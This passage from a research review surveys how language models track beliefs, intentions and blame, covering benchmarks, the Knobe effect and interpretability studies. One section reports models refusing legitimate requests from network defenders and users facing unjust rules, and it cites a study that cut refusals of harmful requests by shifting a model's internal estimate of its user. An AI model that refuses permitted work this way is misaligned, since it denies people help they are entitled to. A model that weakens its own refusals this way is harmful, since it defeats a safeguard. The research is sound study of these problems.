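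You and colleagues built a benchmark, HOPTOM, in which every main question has its full effective order. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in September 2026:

| Order of belief | GPT-6 Sol, answering directly | Average of the four models, answering directly | Average of the four models, step by step | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.0% | 73.5% | 90.3% | 58.3% |
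| Second | 62.0% | 44.6% | 62.0% | 31.7% |
| Third | 58.5% | 43.6% | 49.8% | 58.3% |
| Fourth | 32.5% | 20.0% | 39.3% | 6.7% |
| Fifth | 36.0% | 21.9% | 34.8% | 11.7% |

The step-by-step figures cover only prose stories, while the direct figures also include dialogues. With extended thinking, the models' average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. First-order questions are thus close to solved for the best models when they reason first, but higher-order questions are not. The human figures come from twenty people who each read three stories and could not look back at them, so the comparison doesn't show that models understand other minds better than people do.

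The answer format mattered even more for Claude Opus 5.5. On the prose stories, including some easier control questions, it scored 34.0% when it had to produce the answer itself and 92.4% when it could choose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol barely improved, from 55.4% to 58.3%. Options can give clues or let a model eliminate wrong answers, so a high multiple-choice score doesn't show that the model could work out the belief unaided.

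Hi-ToM is a multiple-choice test, and GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each score about 80% on it when they reason step by step. The benchmark presents each of its 600 questions twice, and in 138 cases the official answers to the two copies differ. A model that gives both copies the same answer can therefore get at most 88.5% of them right. Hi-ToM may be nearly solved, but scores on it are weak evidence of how well models track fourth-order beliefs.

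You and colleagues also analysed the wrong answers of two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's were the right answer to a shorter question, like "the car" in the example. At second order, most errors gave the last-named person's own belief, like "the shed". To find out what led to the answers that fit a shorter question, the researchers hid paragraphs of the story one at a time. In 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, the most influential paragraph was the one that supported the answer to the shorter question. The models had found a relevant event but used it for the wrong person's point of view, which overall accuracy figures would not have revealed.

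### From what Mary knows to what Mary does

Recognising that someone is unaware of a fact is useful only if the model then takes it into account. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

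| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

Three of the judgment scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that these models consistently called the person unreasonable for ignoring something she could not have known. The models probably did not lose track of events, because the stories are short and they answered the first question correctly. They probably did not confuse one person with another either, since usually nobody else in the story matters. The behaviour errors look like knowledge leaks that appear only when the model uses what it knows. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a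 neighbour sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control, even when it reasoned step by step.

The judgment errors are harder to interpret. A model might correctly track that Mary knew nothing about the mould and still rate the purchase as unreasonable because it turned out badly. As with a severe verdict on Ben, the score alone does not show whether the model applied a harsh standard or made a mistake about what she knew.

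Reminding a model of its own first answer helps some models much more than others. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgment, while GPT-4o's reached 82.8% and only 42.2%. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) studied three smaller open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people knew in 99.4% of cases but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%, or 63.2% with a reminder. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the size of the gap depends on the testing method. Showing Llama solved examples improved its predictions but lowered its accuracy on judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%, so getting a model to apply a person's knowledge to one question evidently doesn't ensure that it will do so for the next.

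Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, found a similar weakness when GPT-4o-mini had to choose what a character would do in a simulated situation. One character asks another to open a window with a broken handle. If the speaker doesn't know about the handle, the words are a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both know, the speaker may instead be asking whether the window can still be opened. The model often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. Such errors could come from misreading the remark or from mixing up who knew about the handle.

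### Pictures and negotiations

Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten models that process both images and text, using 5,095 questions about social scenes from different cultures. Newer models reached up to 93.9% accuracy overall, but all ten struggled with false beliefs, scoring from 19% to 83%. The researchers warn that the models may have favoured positive descriptions of people whatever the picture showed. A model with this bias could attribute a kind intention to someone without working out what that person was thinking. They also cite MuMA-ToM, a 2024 test in which tracking several people's mental states at once made the task considerably harder.

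In all these tests the model observes other people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, instead had models from two families negotiate with each other over job offers and supply contracts. Each side had a private table showing how many points each of five issues was worth to it. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue. The models reached a deal in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but 76.6% of those deals missed the best outcome on the shared issue, about the same rate as choosing at random among deals acceptable to both sides.

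Afterwards, the models identified their partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models were allowed to misrepresent their priorities in half the negotiations, so even a perfect reader might have got some wrong. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test that did not depend on how much the partner had revealed. They gave the same transcript to a model that had taken no part in the negotiation and changed only that model's own table of points. Its answer should have stayed the same, because the partner's words and offers had not changed. But the model identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own table matched the partner's, and 51.6% when its interests were the reverse of the partner's.

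The models had partly attributed their own wants to the partner. This effect comes from their assigned role, and it can produce right answers as well as wrong ones. The design isolates it as the robbery story does, where Ben and Cole exchange knowledge and the verdict on Ana should not change. None of the other tests described here changes one party's state of mind while holding the evidence about another fixed.

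Li and colleagues also asked the negotiators what their partner believed about them. The negotiators predicted the partner's stated belief correctly 72.5% of the time, although that belief was right only 51.2% of the time. Both sides had read the same conversation and could misread it in the same way, so a model can score well on a second-order question about its partner because both made the same mistake.

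## Judging what each person intended

A reader can know what Cole knew without knowing what he was trying to do. "Intention" can mean several things, and Ana, Ben and Cole had different intentions under most of those meanings.

A person intends an act if they do it on purpose. Ana used the knife, Ben drove and Cole left the till open, all on purpose. They also intend a result if they act in order to bring it about. Ana cut the customer in order to wound, and Cole left the till open so that Ana could take the money. Ben drove so that Ana could collect a debt. His driving also helped the theft, but he didn't intend that result.

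A person can foresee a result without intending it. Suppose Cole shares the till with a colleague and realises that the owner will suspect her. He foresees her trouble but doesn't intend it, because his plan would work just as well if the owner never suspected anyone. As a rough test, a person intends a foreseen result if their plan would fail without it, and otherwise only foresees it.

A motive is the reason behind an intention. Cole might have helped Ana because she promised him a share, because she threatened him or because they are old friends, but in each case he intended to help her steal. Ben may also have driven her because they are friends. The two men would then have the same motive but different intentions, so a model that inferred intention from motive would fail to tell their intentions apart.

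An act can also be intentional under one description and not under another, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in the 1950s. Ben intentionally drove Ana to the shop and, in doing so, unintentionally drove a robber to a robbery. The summary "Ben drove the robber to the shop" is therefore accurate about what he did but misleading about what he intended. Criminal law draws similar distinctions when it defines mens rea, the mental element of a crime.

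### How harm changes the judgment in people

A reader has to infer a person's intention from what the person did, knew, said and stood to gain. The inference should rest on what the person could foresee at the time, but people also consider how things turned out. This outcome bias may also explain the models' harsh verdicts on Mary in the mouldy crisps case.

In experiments published in 2008, the psychologist Fiery Cushman used stories that independently varied whether a person wanted to cause harm, whether the person believed the act would cause it, and whether any harm occurred. When participants judged how wrong the act was, they relied mainly on what the person wanted and believed. When they judged how much blame or punishment the person deserved, they gave more weight to the actual harm. A verdict can therefore depend on the outcome without resting on a mistake about intention. If Ana's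 knife had missed, many people would punish her less while agreeing that she had meant to wound.

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that whether people judge an act intentional can depend on whether its result is harmful. He told people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. When Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he had helped the environment intentionally.

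The difference, now called the Knobe effect, can't be due to luck, because the chairman knew the result in advance in both stories. He was also equally indifferent to the harm and the help. By the rough test above, he intended neither, since he would still have made his profit without them.

Researchers disagree about whether the effect is an error. One view is that people's disapproval of the chairman distorts their judgment about a question of fact. Knobe has argued that moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily decide what counts as intentional. His view has some merit, because the chairman who harms the environment has to set aside a reason against his plan, while the one who helps it does not. Developers have grounds to remove the effect from a model if it is a distortion. But if Knobe is right, a model that shows the effect has learned how people use the word "intentional".

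### Early comparisons of models with people

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 144 stories about causes and 62 about moral permissibility from 24 cognitive science papers, and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. In one moral story, an explosives expert kills a teenager with a cinderblock to stop him from accidentally setting off a charge that would bring a building down on a crowd. The researchers sorted the human and model answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", and counted how often they matched. GPT-4 agreed with people on 41.9% of the moral stories and 43.1% of the causal ones, the highest rates among the models tested.

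People generally find harm more acceptable when it is a side effect than when it is a necessary means to an end. Nie and colleagues found no model that clearly shared this preference. This suggests models in 2023 made little use of the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it, but the researchers never asked the models directly what anybody intended.

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to fill in templates for 50 scenarios, each in eight versions. In one scenario, an architect called Noor renovates a city park, which deprives residents of it for a while. The versions differ in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor causes it or fails to prevent it. A hundred people judged 80 of the 400 items, rating whether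 the act was permissible and whether the character intended the bad result. GPT-4 and Claude-2 answered the same questions.

People and both models gave higher intention ratings when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable, though the researchers describe the effects as rather weak. The models' intention ratings are hard to interpret because both models often gave either a neutral answer that avoided the question or the lowest possible rating. The two models' intention ratings correlated at only 0.30, compared with 0.63 for their permissibility ratings. GPT-4 also couldn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions of an item at once, so the researchers had to request them separately.

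In the versions where Noor fails to act, her colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't stop it. People rated Noor's intention about the same as when she did the work herself. They may have thought that letting a colleague do harm is as deliberate as doing it, or they may have attributed the colleague's plan to Noor, which would be a spillover. A question about the colleague's intention would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but the study asked only about Noor.

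### The Knobe effect in fine-tuned models

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested for the Knobe effect with 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. Each model rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. It answered every scenario 283 times, to match the size of an earlier human study.

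The researchers compared each model before and after the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The human figures come from 22 people who rated 20 of the same scenarios.

| Who gave the ratings | Gap before fine-tuning | Harmful side effect, after | Beneficial side effect, after | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
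| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | – | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Fine-tuning increased the gap between intentionality ratings for harmful and beneficial side effects in every model. Llama and Mistral had smaller gaps than people because they rated harmful side effects as slightly more intentional than people did and beneficial ones as far more intentional. They seem ready to call almost any foreseen result intentional. The largest model, Gemma-2-27B, had almost twice the human gap.

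Raimondi and colleagues compared the residual streams for harmful and beneficial scenarios to find where the effect arises. In the fine-tuned models, the streams differed most in the middle-to-late layers. The researchers then patched the raw model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Patching the best layer reduced the gap to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

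The patch is less precise than it appears from those figures. Because the residual stream is a running total, replacing it at one layer also discards the effects of fine-tuning in all the earlier layers. A patch near the end therefore leaves something close to the raw model, which already had hardly any gap. The raw models' even ratings may not reflect good judgment, since a model that ignored the side effect would also rate both kinds alike. Most scores on general benchmarks changed little, but Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%.

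### Models that see too little malice

Models can also judge people's motives more favorably than humans do. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story about Dr Bauer, a physician who learns that his colleague Dr Schmitt is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Depending on the version, Bauer keeps quiet, reports it inside the clinic, goes to the authorities or tells the press. The model rates on a six-point scale how much Bauer acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm Schmitt.

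Google's Gemma 4 12B rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. When Bauer reported the fraud, it rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also rated his wish to harm lower and his concern for others higher when he reported the fraud.

Wu and Shi tested whether the model internally represented malice that its ratings left out. They trained probes on texts that state a person's motive outright, then put the probe's reading and the model's own rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level of texts that state the motive and 0 the level of texts that state its opposite. When Bauer reported inside the clinic, the wish to harm scored 0.10 on the probe and –0.02 in the rating, a difference that could be chance. Concern for others scored 0.05 on the probe and 0.79 in the rating. The probes thus found no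 clear sign of unstated malice, but the model rated Bauer's concern for others far higher than its internal state indicated.

The researchers asked people and Gemma to explain, in their own words, the behaviour of Stephan, an insurance employee in a similar story. Depending on what he did, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added a sentence about him moving an armchair, it was 7% or less.

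This leniency is consistent with the Knobe effect. In the story about Bill, he knows his gadget will kill, whereas Bauer exposes a fraud and any damage to Schmitt is incidental. In both cases, the model's judgement of the act may affect its judgement of the person's mind, so that bad acts seem more deliberate and good ones better motivated.

In almost all of these studies, the model judges only one person. Bill is alone in his story, and although Schmitt appears in Bauer's, the model never has to say what Schmitt wanted. These studies can therefore show that harm, or the moral quality of an act, affects how a model judges intention, but not that the model has confused one person's intention with another's. Wu and Shi could have tested for such confusion by giving the grudge to a colleague and checking whether the model still attributed it to Stephan. In *MoCa*, the researchers came closer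 when they read 80 explanations that four models gave for judgments that differed from people's. They counted an explanation as a hallucination if it contradicted the story, for example by saying that a character did something they hadn't done. The small model text-curie-001 hallucinated in 11 of its 20 explanations and GPT-4 in none, but the count doesn't separate misattributed acts from other contradictions.

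### The narrator and the other character

A model may also treat the narrator of a story differently from the other characters. Purkayastha, Kushare and colleagues introduced CoMoral in *Common Sense vs. Morality* (2026). It is a set of 802 short dilemmas that each contain something impossible, such as a kindergarten child with a naturally grown beard. The impossibility concerns the narrator in 475 dilemmas ("I am five") and another character in 327 ("my friend is five"). The tested model answers the question at the end of each story, and a larger model checks whether the answer mentions the impossibility.

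All ten models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters, detected fewer contradictions about the narrator than about another character. The best, Llama-3.1-8B, detected 22.0% of those about the narrator and 30.1% of those about another character. When prompted to point out contradictions, it detected 83.1% and 86.8%, respectively. Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat a narrator's statements as fact.

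That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with this dataset. The two groups contain different stories, so one group may have had easier contradictions. A model might also hesitate to tell a user who writes "I am five" that this can't be true. In addition, the method called for 440 stories about narrators before any deletions, fewer than the 475 in the final set, and some of the reported overall accuracies don't fit the figures for the two groups.

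CoMoral doesn't test judgments about intentions, and its contradictions involve subjects such as moonlight and beards. But if the pattern is real, it would matter for witness statements, which people give in the first person. A model might accept Ana's statement "I went there to collect a debt" more readily than the same claim about her from Ben. It would then attribute Ben's innocent purpose to Ana because she was the one telling the story.

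### The person asking and the person described

People who ask a chatbot for help often describe someone else's wrongdoing. A woman who asks how her former partner could be tracking her phone has to mention tracking, and a model that attributed his purpose to her might refuse to answer. This would be a spillover from a person in the story to the person telling it, as in Bernklau's case. No study seems to measure how often models refuse stalking victims for this reason, so the available evidence comes from related questions.

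A model's estimate of what its user wants affects whether it refuses. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), shifting that estimate inside a model from hostile to benign cut refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%.

The closest case that has been measured is in computer security, where people who defend a network have to discuss the attacks they are trying to stop. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which every participant was a defender. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of requests with an equivalent meaning that didn't contain such words. Saying that the work was authorised didn't remove the difference.

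The attacker's vocabulary evidently counted against the defenders, but that doesn't prove that the models mistook them for attackers. The paper's explanation is that models match keywords, and a model could refuse any message containing "payload" without judging who intends what. Asking the model what the user intends and what the attacker intends would help to distinguish the two explanations.

A model can also refuse to help a user even when it correctly identifies who is in the wrong. According to *Blind Refusal* (2026), models gave usable help in only about a quarter of cases where a user wanted to get around an unjust, absurd or illegitimate rule. In one case, GPT-5.4 recognised that a rule about food was unfair to the user but still declined to help her get around it, citing a health risk to her and her baby.

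The only figures on partner abuse itself come from *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), a study of the quality of advice. The study put questions about spyware, hijacked accounts and hidden trackers to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots designed for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Experts found fault with 86% of the answers they assessed, though all four attempted to answer every question. But the prompt for GPT-4o and Claude always introduced the user as a victim of partner abuse who wanted to stay safe, so the study can't show whether the models would have refused a victim who simply asked how phone tracking works.

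A model that relies on alarming words can refuse a victim, but the same study also found signs of the opposite mistake, helping an abuser. Some of the questions the researchers collected from public forums seemed to come from abusers, including one asking for spyware that works on a recent iPhone. All four systems could assist with such questions, and Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of them. GPT-4o and Claude received these questions with the same introduction about a victim, so they may have accepted the stated role and overlooked what the question suggested. A model that relies on the introduction can give an abuser help meant for a victim.

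## Dividing responsibility and blame among several people

A reader who knows what Ana, Ben and Cole each did, knew and intended still has to decide how much blame each deserves. If a language model's verdict differs from most people's, the model may have mixed up the actors, or it may only have weighed the same facts differently. Knowing how people divide blame helps distinguish the two cases.

### The path model of blame

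The psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe blame as the result of a series of questions in which each answer determines what comes next. They call this the path model:

1. Did an event violate a norm?
2. Did somebody cause it? If nobody did, people may be angry or sad, but they have no one to blame.
3. Did that person bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the person's reasons? Good reasons reduce blame to a minimum, and bad ones raise it to the maximum.
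5. If not, should the person have prevented the event, and could they have? Blame depends on both the duty and the ability.

One person can be on different paths for different outcomes. Cole helped with the theft intentionally, so his reasons matter, and he deserves less blame if Ana threatened him than if she promised him a share. He didn't intend the wound, so his blame for it depends on whether he had a duty to protect the customer and whether he could have foreseen the danger. Ben is on the unintentional path for both the theft and the wound. A model that wrongly concluded that Ben knew about the theft would put him on the intentional path and look for his reasons for helping a thief, instead of considering whether he should have guessed.

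Malle and colleagues also distinguish blaming a person from judging an act wrong. People accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but someone who blames a person must be able to give grounds, such as what that person knew or could have prevented. Blame is therefore easier to check than a judgment of wrongness, because its grounds should be facts about a particular person.

People sometimes blame one person for what another did. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe discuss this "vicarious blame" in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, which sets out an earlier version of the blame model. In their example, a dog bites a child in a park, and people blame the owner for letting it run loose, which is the owner's own failure. Similarly, a language model can blame a supervisor for a subordinate's mistake without making a spillover error if the supervisor had a duty to prevent the mistake and could have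 done so. It makes that error if it attributes the subordinate's act or knowledge to the supervisor.

The earlier version also explains why the path model has no separate step for responsibility. Researchers had used that word to mean causing an event, foreseeing it, intending it, having a duty to prevent it, or deserving blame for it. So two people who disagree about whether Ben is "responsible" may be answering different questions.

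Psychologists disagree about whether people settle the facts before they assign blame. In a 1992 study by Mark Alicke, people judged that a driver was more of a cause of his car accident if he was speeding home to hide cocaine than if he was speeding home to hide a present for his parents. Alicke took this as evidence that people blame first and then adjust their view of the facts. Malle and colleagues reply that people may have inferred that the man with the cocaine was more reckless, an inference the study didn't measure. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that people may go back and forth between blame and its causes, each influencing the other. If so, a wrong statement about what someone knew could result from blaming that person as well as lead to it.

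### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Computer scientists have tried to make these judgments exact. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, defined a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's choice. Someone who did not cause the outcome at all has a degree of 0.

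Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five had switched sides, the vote would have been 6 to 5 and each of the remaining six would have been decisive. A winning voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change to make that voter decisive. Here k is 5, so each of the eleven has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

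These degrees are not shares of a fixed total, since the six winning voters have a degree of 1 each. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they don't behave like probabilities either. Two people who agree on the facts can also calculate different degrees if they regard different changes as possible.

The degree of responsibility depends on what happened and not on what anybody knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the actor should have expected to have, given their beliefs before acting:

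blame = Σ Pr(s) · responsibility(s)

Here s stands for each situation the actor considered possible, and Pr(s) is how likely they thought it was. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of the men knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each man thought there was a one in ten chance that his rifle had the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

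The definitions also apply to the robbery. Assume that Ana could not have reached the shop without Ben or opened the till without Cole, that she would not have attacked anyone if the theft had been impossible, and that each of them was certain of their beliefs.

| Actor | Responsibility for the theft | Blame for the theft | Blame for the wound | Blame for the theft if Ben and Cole swap knowledge |
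|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cole | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three were necessary, so their degrees of responsibility are the same in both versions. Only Ben's and Cole's degrees of blame swap. If Ben had thought there was a 10% chance that Ana was going to steal, his degree of blame for the theft in the first version would be 0.1.

Blame sometimes depends on what an actor should have believed rather than what the actor did believe. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. They note that a legal argument may depend more on what the doctor should have known. The calculation is then the same, but it uses the beliefs a competent doctor would have had.

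Both definitions leave out the actor's intentions and alternatives by design. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) adds that they ignore how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Cole would have a degree of blame of 1 for the theft even if Ana had threatened to kill him, whereas the path model would excuse him at the fourth question. The formula helps show how much depends on one person's beliefs, but it can't give a full moral verdict.

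### Those who decide and those who carry it out

When one person makes a decision and another carries it out, people tend to hold the decider more responsible for any harm. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues asked 144 people about an oil spill modelled on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. One company had made all the decisions about installing a faulty rig, another had installed it, and a third owned it. Participants rated the deciding company's blame at 78.8 out of 100, the installer's at 60.8 and the owner's at 46.5. When they had to divide the blame among the three, they gave 44% to the decider and 32% to the installer.

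However, the deciding company in this story had also failed to trigger a safety device that would have prevented the spill, so some of its extra blame may be for that failure.

The researchers' other experiments avoid this problem. The researchers adapted Knobe's story, in which a vice president brings the chairman a plan that harms the environment. They added wording that describes the chairman as deciding and the vice president as carrying out the decision. They then combined ratings of blame and intention into one score from 0 to 100. Among 164 people, the chairman scored 73.2 for the harm and the vice president 63.9. In an earlier version with 56 people, the scores were almost equal, at 78.0 and 76.8. When the plan helped the environment, the larger group gave the vice president the higher score, 54.1 compared with 29.0 for the chairman.

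The preference for blaming whoever makes the decision seems real but varies in strength. It may partly be a preference for blaming powerful people, because the chairman outranks the vice president and Gantman and colleagues did not separate rank from decision-making. A story in which the highest-ranking person leaves the important choice to someone else would separate the two.

### A general, a platoon leader and a soldier

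*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) includes a story about an artillery exercise. A general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The platoon leader and the soldier under him know that workers are cleaning inside building A, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader orders a strike on A, and it injures the workers. For each of the three men, a model must rate responsibility and blame separately as "high", "medium", "low" or "no".

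The story belongs to SAB-Bench, a benchmark of 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. Of these, 4,776 are about invented scenarios with two or three people each, who may have no special ties, be supervisor and subordinate or parent and child, or belong to a chain of command. The other 2,863 come from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. An AI model rewrote the posts as short stories. The questions about each of these stories concern only one person, so more than a third of the benchmark's questions don't test how a model divides blame among people.

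Yu and colleagues also recorded five facts about each person, which they call dimensions:

- intention, meaning whether the person performed the act deliberately;
- voluntariness, meaning whether they acted freely and not under orders or pressure;
- foreknowledge, meaning whether they knew or should have foreseen what would happen;
- controllability, meaning whether they were able to prevent it;
- obligation, meaning whether they had a duty to prevent it.

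Intention here concerns the act, not its result, so Ben and Cole both acted with intention. They differ in foreknowledge, as do the general and the platoon leader.

Two experts in social psychology supplied the correct answers, working independently and without seeing the five dimensions. They agreed on 86.8% of 8,800 questions, and Yu and colleagues dropped the other 1,161. The remaining answers are reliable in that both experts agreed on them, but they represent only those two people's judgments, and the hardest cases are probably missing. Because the researchers dropped single questions rather than whole scenarios, some scenarios no longer have an agreed answer for every person in them.

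Grok-4.3 did best of the 32 models tested, giving the experts' answer 58% of the time, averaged over responsibility, blame and four styles of prompt. Always giving the most common answer would match the experts on about 41% of the responsibility questions. Larger open models generally did better than smaller ones. Many of the commercial models were small versions, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

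### Wrong severity or wrong person

Grok-4.3 scored 58%, but in the other 42% of cases it could have picked out the right person and answered "medium" where the experts answered "high". Yu and colleagues therefore also ranked the people in each invented scenario from least to most responsible or blameworthy and compared the model's ranking with the experts'. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and –1 if it is reversed.

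The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose that the experts had given the general "low", the platoon leader "high" and the soldier "medium":

| Imagined model | General | Platoon leader | Soldier | Exact matches | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too lenient to everyone | No | Medium | Low | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| Swaps the general and the platoon leader | High | Low | Medium | 1 of 3 | –1 |
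| Swaps the platoon leader and the soldier | Low | Medium | High | 1 of 3 | 0.5 |

The lenient model has the lowest accuracy, but it is the only one that ranks the three men correctly by blame. Ranking is therefore a better test than accuracy of whether a model blames the right person.

Grok-4.3's average rank correlation was 0.627, again the highest. This is hard to convert into a rate of mistakes. If every scenario had three people and no ties, it would mean a mistake in about three quarters of scenarios if each mistake swapped two people next to each other in the ranking, but only about one in five if each mistake reversed the whole order.

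The models also ranked blame more accurately than responsibility. Grok-4.3 scored 0.702 on blame and 0.552 on responsibility, and most other models showed the same pattern. Yet most models matched the experts' exact answers more often on responsibility. The models seem to have identified fairly well who was more to blame, but the amounts of blame they assigned differed from the experts'.

The appendices break the scores down by how the people are related. These are the rank correlations for responsibility:

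| Model | No special ties | Supervisor or parent | Chain of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.665 | 0.231 | 0.320 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.645 | 0.334 | 0.303 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.661 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.617 | 0.258 | 0.258 |

All four models did much worse when one person had authority over another. Their scores for ranking blame also fell, though less sharply. Grok-4.3's score fell from 0.757 when the people had no special ties to 0.484 when one was the other's supervisor or parent. One would expect this if models confused the superior with the subordinate, or assumed that the person in charge must have known what was happening.

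For supervisors and parents, however, the scoring probably explains part of the drop. Those scenarios have only two people, so a ranking can only be right, reversed or tied. A tie seems to count as 0, since the program that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0. That program answered "high" to every responsibility question about an invented scenario and was right on 60.22% of the questions about supervisors, parents and those under them. The experts must therefore have given both people "high" fairly often, and in those cases even a perfect model would presumably get 0. The best of the 32 models on these questions, GPT-5-mini, was right on only 51.88%, so the models also disagreed with the experts about severity.

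Ties explain less of the drop in the chain-of-command scenarios, which involve three people and which the same program got right only 34.50% of the time. But the experts also agreed with each other less when one person had authority over another. For the English responsibility questions, their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect was 0.91 with no special relationship, 0.81 in a chain of command and 0.77 with a supervisor or parent. Reasonable people differ on how far an order excuses the person who obeys it. A model that blames the soldier more than the experts do may correctly identify who chose the building but treat obedience as less of an excuse.

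GPT-5-mini matched the experts on blame in 59.89% of cases where the person knew or should have known what would happen, but in only 35.50% where the person had no way of knowing. Grok-4.3 had almost no gap, with 60.91% and 59.11%. Knowledge leaks could produce GPT-5-mini's gap, because a model that credited the general with the platoon leader's knowledge would blame the general too much. The gap could also come from a harsh view of people who cause harm in ignorance, which earlier tests suggested in the case of Mary and the mouldy crisps. Yu and colleagues warn against reading these differences as effects of foreknowledge itself, because the two groups also contain different scenarios.

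A simple rule that calculated answers from the correct values of all five dimensions matched the experts on only 46.91% of the blame questions, compared with 60.03% for Grok-4.3. The rule had the right values for each person, so its errors cannot come from confusing one person's knowledge with another's. They must come from how it weighed the facts or from facts that the five dimensions leave out, and the models' errors could have the same sources.

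SAB-Bench could separate these explanations quite easily, since it already records whether each man in the artillery story knew about the workers. Asking the model whether each man knew, before asking about blame, would show whether a harsh verdict on the general depends on a belief that he knew.

### Intention and obligation inside five models

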